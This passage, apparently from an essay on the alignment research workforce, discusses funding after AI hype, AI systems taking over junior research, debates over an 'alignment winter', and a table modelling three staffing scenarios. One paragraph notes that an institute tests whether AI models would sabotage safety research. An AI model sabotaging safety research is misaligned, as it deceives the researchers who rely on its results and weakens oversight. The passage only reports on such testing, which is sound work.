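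Bias did move out of the institute's remit, and crime became more prominent. A list of publications can't show how many people work on each topic, so alignment's share of the staff may have risen or fallen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute, so its budget didn't collapse. The new name may have helped to win that money, but so may the hacking incidents of 2026.

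### What if AI systems do the research?

None of the earlier fields could use software to replace the people it lost. If AI systems could do good alignment research, the field might lose half its staff and still run more experiments than before. AI systems could also recover neglected work, such as the early machine translation research that Jonathan Slocum's generation never learned about. They could read everything published on such a subject in a few hours, but they couldn't recover what researchers never wrote down.

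The same systems might reduce the number of people entering the field. Organisations would probably give them junior researchers' tasks first, since these are often the best defined. That would save money immediately, but in ten years fewer people would have the experience to judge the quality of the research. Spending would also shift from salaries to computing, which would favour AI companies over universities.

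Alignment has a further difficulty, because its researchers would be relying on AI systems whose trustworthiness they are still studying. The AI Security Institute already tests whether AI models would sabotage safety research. Until researchers can rule out sabotage, they will need experienced people to check the results. Losing those people could do more harm than it did in earlier fields, even if the total amount of research kept rising.

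### Arguments about an alignment winter

Few writers have argued directly about an alignment winter, and most of the debate concerns what a general AI winter would do to alignment. *The prospect of an AI winter* gave a 5 percent chance of a general winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. It was partly a reply to William Eden, who expected a winter because he thought AI was too unreliable, would run into hardware limits and might not make enough money. AI has since improved far more than Eden expected, but his concern about money is harder to dismiss. Huxiu reports that the four largest cloud companies plan to spend over $700 billion on data centres and AI chips in 2026, and that Amazon's capital spending will soon exceed the cash its operations bring in.

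*What happens if we have another AI winter* questions the view that an AI winter would be good for alignment because it would allow more time for research. Researchers who had warned of powerful AI by 2030 would lose credibility and influence, and critics would call the warnings "just another moral panic". The most important companies and governments might also stick to their plans and reach the same point ten years later.

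The financial evidence supports the pessimists. Extra time helped neural-network researchers because universities kept paying many of them. Much of alignment's expected funding comes from AI wealth, so a crash could give alignment researchers more time but also eliminate their salaries.

Alignment could also have its own winter while AI continued to boom. MIRI thinks the research is too slow. If major donors came to agree, they could move their money to policy, and company researchers could move to capabilities work. But *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calls for more than doubling the field's growth rate, and employers are competing for staff. *What just happened?* suggests another outcome, in which the field keeps its money and name but works increasingly on improving AI products. That seems more likely than a sudden winter, because companies are hiring so fast.

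### Three scenarios for the workforce

The earlier formula for a field's size, which subtracts the people who leave and adds those who join, gives rough estimates for these possibilities. The estimates start from the 2025 count of about 600 technical safety staff. Every rate below is an assumption. The baseline assumes the field keeps growing at its long-run rate of 21 percent a year.

- **A large funder withdraws.** Suppose that 175 people, half of the 350 outside universities, government and the four largest companies, depend on one donor. Half of them leave in the first year, like the Super Collider's physicists, and 10 percent of everyone else does too. That makes about 130 departures, or 22 percent. Entry falls to 10 percent, then recovers to 20 percent as other donors step in.
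- **Confidence falls while money stays.** A quarter of the workforce leaves each year, mostly for capabilities work. Employers can still pay, so they fill every vacancy with a newcomer.
- **Entry stops.** The exit rate stays at 10 percent but nobody joins, perhaps because AI systems do the junior work.

| Scenario | Exit rate | Entry rate | Staff after 1 year | Staff after 3 years | Original 600 still there after 3 years |
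|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 31% | 726 | 1,063 | 437 |
| Funder withdraws | 22%, then 10% | 10%, then 20% | 530 | 641 | 381 |
| Confidence falls | 25% | 25% | 600 | 600 | 253 |
| Entry stops | 10% | 0 | 540 | 437 | 437 |

The last column assumes that newcomers and existing staff leave at the same rate.

The loss of confidence leaves the total number of people unchanged, but the most experienced leave. Replacements would be easy to find, but fewer people could supervise them. If the boom raised the annual exit rate to 40 percent, about 130 of the original 600 people would remain after three years.

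When people stop joining the field, it ends up less than half the size it would have been in the baseline, even though the same number of the original staff remain.

The recovery after a funder withdraws depends on other donors appearing. If entry stayed at 10 percent, the workforce would remain at 530. A crash in AI company valuations could be worse, because it might remove a large funder and stop entry at the same time. With the same exit rates and no newcomers, the workforce would fall to 470 after one year and 381 after three. But AI companies would be cutting jobs too, so fewer alignment researchers could leave for capabilities work.
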